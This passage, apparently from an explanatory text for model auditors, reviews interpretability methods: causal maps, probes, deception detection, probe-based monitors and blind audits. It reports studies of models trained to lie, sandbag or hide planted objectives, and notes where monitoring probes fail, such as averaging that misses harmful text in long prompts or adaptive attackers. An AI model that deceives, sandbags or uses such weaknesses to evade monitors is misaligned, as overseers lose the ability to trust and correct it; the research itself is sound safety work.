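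The assumptions suggest that this happens because the map may perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Since the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value and place it in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After a swap, the map has to convert the new combination of coordinates back into an activation. It can produce one that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer, because the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

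The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that violate the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear map on language models with random weights, which cannot do the two-names task, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. This accuracy was also over 80% for a network with random weights on the task of comparing two pairs.

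One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the two-names task, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and alignment improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this restriction some support, reporting no known example of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in nonlinear form. But other networks do use nonlinear forms, so an auditor who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network holds. Sutter and colleagues advise the restriction only where there is reason to believe the model represents the feature linearly.

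Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. But the same kind of map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ from the training data in relevant ways.

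### Spurious pathways

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the map is restricted to linear functions. A linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Together, they can look like a variable that the network uses.

For example, suppose a layer in a model that does addition contains two numbers. The first, c, is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise. The second, t, is the tens digit of the answer. The later layers use t but not c. For 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 9.

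A researcher who wants to find a "carry the one" variable can use the new coordinates u = c and v = t − c, which are 1 and 8 for 27 + 64. The researcher then replaces u with 0, taken from a sum that needs no carrying. Converting back gives t = v + u = 8, so the network answers 81, which is what the algorithm gives without the carry. The same swap works for every pair of sums. Yet the later layers never use c, so setting c to zero and leaving t alone changes no answer.

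The paper proves that such maps exist under fairly mild conditions on how well the two directions separate inputs and outputs. It proves a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions. In one experiment, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

The addition experiment is more worrying, because researchers had proposed the carry variable as a plausible part of how models add. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation appeared to locate this variable. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems not to need these dimensions for addition, although other components might have compensated for their loss.

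The ablation test shows why it helps to use several criteria. High accuracy under swapping shows that a researcher can control the output through these coordinates. Ablation tests whether the model depends on them, and neither result implies the other.

Some researchers would accept an explanation if it lets them control the model. In an earlier dispute over similar cases, Makelov and colleagues called the explanations illusions because they used directions that normally had no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions was not necessarily a fault, and that the explanations could still predict and control the model. That is enough for an engineer who wants to steer the model, but not for an auditor who has to report how the model reaches its decisions when no one is steering it.

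### Claims that more than one explanation cannot undermine

If several circuits can produce a behaviour, the claim that one of them is "the circuit" is probably false, but the claim that at least one circuit of a given size can produce it may still be true. He et al. develop tests for the second kind of claim. The researcher sets a success threshold and checks whether replacing the activations of some set of at most k components, all together, gives a result above it. The researcher accepts the claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of wrongly accepting it below a chosen level, whatever the true mechanism is.

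The number of interventions the test needs depends on how far the best set is above the threshold. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. He et al. preregistered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. The existence of other circuits does not weaken these results, because He et al. did not claim that there was only one.

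The results do not automatically carry over to another model. Among 30 networks that all performed a simple task perfectly, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1. As with feature rankings, an auditor has to test the version the developer deploys.

This non-uniqueness differs from the failure of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which can leave an auditor not knowing how the model behaves on inputs similar to an applicant's. An auditor who patches 12 neurons and sees "Scar" become "Simba" has learned one fact about the model's behavior. Finding a second group of neurons with the same effect would show that the first group isn't the only one that can cause the change, but the first measurement would still be correct.

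A correctly measured effect may still be a poor guide to how the network behaves in normal use. Patching can put a network into a state that no real input produces, much as changing one entry on a loan form can describe an applicant who could not exist. Auditors should therefore prefer replacement values from realistic inputs and report which values they used.

Suppose an auditor copies the activations of some neurons from men's loan applications into otherwise identical applications from women, and 40 of 1,000 refusals become approvals. The auditor can report that figure, along with the neurons and applications tested. But this result doesn't show that the neurons represent sex, or that removing them would make the lender's decisions independent of it. Other neurons might carry the same information, as in the network where either a guarantor or collateral was enough. For the same reason,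 an ablation that changes no decisions doesn't show that the model makes no use of sex.

In this case, the auditor could have learned more about the lender's decisions by changing the entry for sex. Internal interventions are more useful when there is no such entry, for example when a model infers an applicant's gender from hobbies on a résumé. The auditor can then try to change the inferred gender inside the model without changing the résumé, but first has to find, often with a probe, where the model represents gender.

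## What probes of internal activations can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model infers gender from hobbies could run the model on résumés by people of known gender, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to separate the women's résumés from the men's. If the probe also works on new résumés, the activations contain information about gender, though the model might not use that information when it scores applicants.

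### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear. If x₁, …, x_d are the activations at the chosen layer, the probe computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A language model produces separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers often average the scores over all the tokens.

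The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with the property scores higher than a random case without it. This is the same quantity as the inspector's AUC in the earlier fairness test. For example, if two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the AUROC is below 0.5, the probe tends to rank cases in the wrong order, and reversing its scores would beat guessing.

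### Control tasks

Activations often retain enough information to identify the input. A powerful enough probe could then learn to compute the property from the activations, even if the model never computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

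| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

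*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as that baseline. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe needs context to tell which, but in the control task the word always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, so the two tasks differ in more than whether ELMo could have learned them. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the way to check whether high accuracy reflects the model or the probe. In the hiring example, the auditor could give each hobby a random label. If a probe predicted those labels nearly as well as it predicted gender, it might only have memorised which hobbies men and women list.

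### Readable, used and transferable

An auditor might use a probe to claim that a property is readable from the activations, that the model uses it, or that the probe will work on new kinds of input. To show that the property is readable, the auditor needs good results on new cases of the same kind as the training data and a control for how much the probe can learn by itself. To show that the model uses it, the auditor has to change the relevant activations and measure the effect on the output. To show that the probe will work on a new kind of input, the auditor has to test it on labelled examples of that kind.

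Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another. A layer can contain information that no later layer uses, like the carry variable in the addition example. A probe can also do well on new inputs by detecting something that nearly always accompanies the property rather than the property itself. Research on deception probes has run into all of these difficulties.

### One deception probe or many

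A fluent lie may look like an honest answer, so developers and auditors would like to detect deception from a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to do this on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probes learned to distinguish which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes could not rely on whether the statement was true.

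They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers, including games and questions that pressured the model to lie. Besides the default pair of instructions, they tried 57 others, some targeting a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
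| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how every probe had scored on it. Picking the highest of many scores produces some gain by luck, but luck does not explain all of this one. The probe that scored best of 16 on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also created a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe trained for the matching type beat the default probe on 12 of these sets, but was among the top three probes on only eight.

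The largest improvement came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software problems with the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

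To find out which choices mattered most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other choice explained more than 3%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Whoever trains the probe therefore has wide discretion, much like a developer who chooses the baseline for a SHAP value. An auditor should fix the instructions before seeing any results, and should be wary if a developer tried many probes and reported only one.

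Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on labels that record which of two instructions the model received, so their results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the probes detect the intent to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the answer stated nothing that could be true or false. A high score at distinguishing the instructions therefore does not show that a probe detects lies.

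### Moving a probe to new inputs

The low scores do not mean the activations lacked the information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap with a probe trained on deceptive role-playing by Llama-3.1-8B. When tested on other kinds of deception, it scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tasks and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on examples from the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

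The role-playing probe had relied on patterns that did not carry over to new datasets. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and used labelled examples from each new dataset to pick the 8 to 15 most useful. A probe restricted to those directions performed almost as well as one trained on the new dataset, even though its weights were learned only from role-playing data. Without labelled examples, they had a language model pick directions that seemed likely to generalise. This raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider trading task, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

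An auditor therefore cannot assume that a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on one kind of deception will detect another kind. Examples may also be hardest to collect for the kinds that matter most.

### When the labels fit two readings

Some probes are meant to detect whether a statement is true, so that an auditor can compare the result with the model's output. Jayabahu shows that a common way of training these probes does not determine what they detect.

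In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give the ally the correct bit and the rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an auditor trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in these conversations, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data and end up with the same weights. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the training data which of the two the probe detects.

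The descriptions come apart when a rival asks. Let s₁ be the probe's score in a random rival conversation where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score in one where the bit is 0. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC for the truth = P(s₁ > s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The scores swap places in the second formula because the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. The two AUROCs therefore always sum to one. (Ties add half their probability to each, which doesn't change the sum.)

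Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who saw only the first probe's result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

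The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy, and this result does not show that the model held a belief about the bit. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. There the probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which simple copying would not explain.

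Testing a probe on held-out honest conversations does not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, and both were perfect on new ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other scored 0.986. The remedy is to include training cases where the candidate labels differ, but for deception this requires known lies, which an auditor may not have.

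The same ambiguity arises outside deception. If an auditor trains a probe to detect whether applicants are qualified, using only cases that a hiring model decided correctly, the probe could just as well be detecting the model's decision.

### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

Even a probe that reads the right property may rely on activations that have little effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

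They then removed groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing 54 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe mainly changed the probe's own score. Removing the direction that the probe had found changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model did use that direction. But the probe's weights did not reliably show which features were responsible for the effect, and Tiwari and colleagues could find that out only by intervening. They studied mainly one layer of one model.

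In a test of 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced which word the model chose, but despite the name "truth probe", removing them did not make its answers more truthful.

Jayabahu's experiments are further evidence that a probe's AUROC does not measure how much its direction influences the model's answers. Adding the direction from the perfect truth probe to the lying model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In another version of the model, the probe that was worse at reading the truth had more influence on the answers.

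### Probes as monitors

A developer who only wants to catch harmful requests needs a probe that works on real traffic, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Their best probes matched language models used as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

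A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss harmful text in a long prompt. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt with a positive average. A prompt with 20 harmful tokens out of 40 averages 2, so the probe flags it, but a prompt with 20 harmful tokens out of 2,000 averages −0.94, so the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues did better with designs that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, but they report that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

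A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its AUROC could be 0.98, but in 100,000 conversations it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of cases went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

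Combining monitors helps most when they fail on different inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both.

These results are good evidence that probes can monitor for harmful requests, where people can check the labels by reading the requests. Deception labels are harder to check because they depend on what the model internally represents as true, which people can't determine from the text alone.

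### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have also tested whether access to internals helps auditors who do not know what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

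After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and deception probes, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and labeled all three innocent models as sandbaggers. Labeling all five innocent would have been correct for three. The probes were more useful than prompting because they correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also responded to the innocent models' unusual behavior, and the auditors found it hard to know which readings to trust.

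The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved innocent models too. The exercise had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it cannot give reliable error rates, but it does show that people can deliberately mislead a probe.

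Auditors did better in a 2025 exercise, in which Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That result does not show how much each kind of access contributed, so Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which they had trained the models not to admit. The auditor was an AI agent, which succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

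With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had no access to internals, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that used internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

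One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation. In 16 attempts with each method, the agent found the bias once by chat, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 15 times with the plain-text tool. Some internal tools also misled the agent. One pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then produced confessions to faults it did not have. The agent's overall success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

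Better results from an internal tool may also just mean that the auditor did not ask the model enough questions. To separate this possibility from a real advantage of the tool, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some explained their rule faithfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attributions improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which inputs drove the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which inputs were present.

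However, planted behaviours may not be a fair test of these tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training used to plant them can damage a model. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models by a gentler method. One internal tool, which translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some negative results are due to how researchers planted the behaviour.

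Most of the internal tools in *AuditBench* and *Pando* were not probes, because training a probe requires labelled examples of the property, so the auditor must already know what to look for. As with planted cues on X-rays, a probe can test for a property the auditor already suspects but is unlikely to reveal an unsuspected one.

### Which claims need an intervention

The auditor of the hiring model might want to write any of the following sentences.

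| Draft sentence | Is a probe enough? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "A linear probe can read applicants' gender from layer 20." | Yes | Results on new résumés and on a control task |
| "This monitor catches 90% of such requests and wrongly flags 1% of others." | Yes | A labelled test on the same kind of traffic, with the cut-off fixed in advance |
| "The model uses gender when it scores résumés." | No | An intervention on the activations that changes the scores |
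| "The model has no information about gender." | No | More than a failed probe, which may have looked in the wrong layer or missed a nonlinear pattern |
| "The model was lying." | No | Evidence of what the model had represented as true, and that its answer departed from it |

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the auditor could take pairs of résumés that differ only in hobbies and swap that part of the activations between them. For comparison, the auditor could make changes of the same size in random directions, to see how much any disturbance changes the scores. If only the probe's direction has a clear effect, the auditor can report that the model uses information along that direction on these résumés. That information might be about hobbies rather than gender, so the auditor should repeat the test with other signals of gender, such as names.

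As with an ablation, a swap that changes nothing would not show that gender plays no part in the scores.
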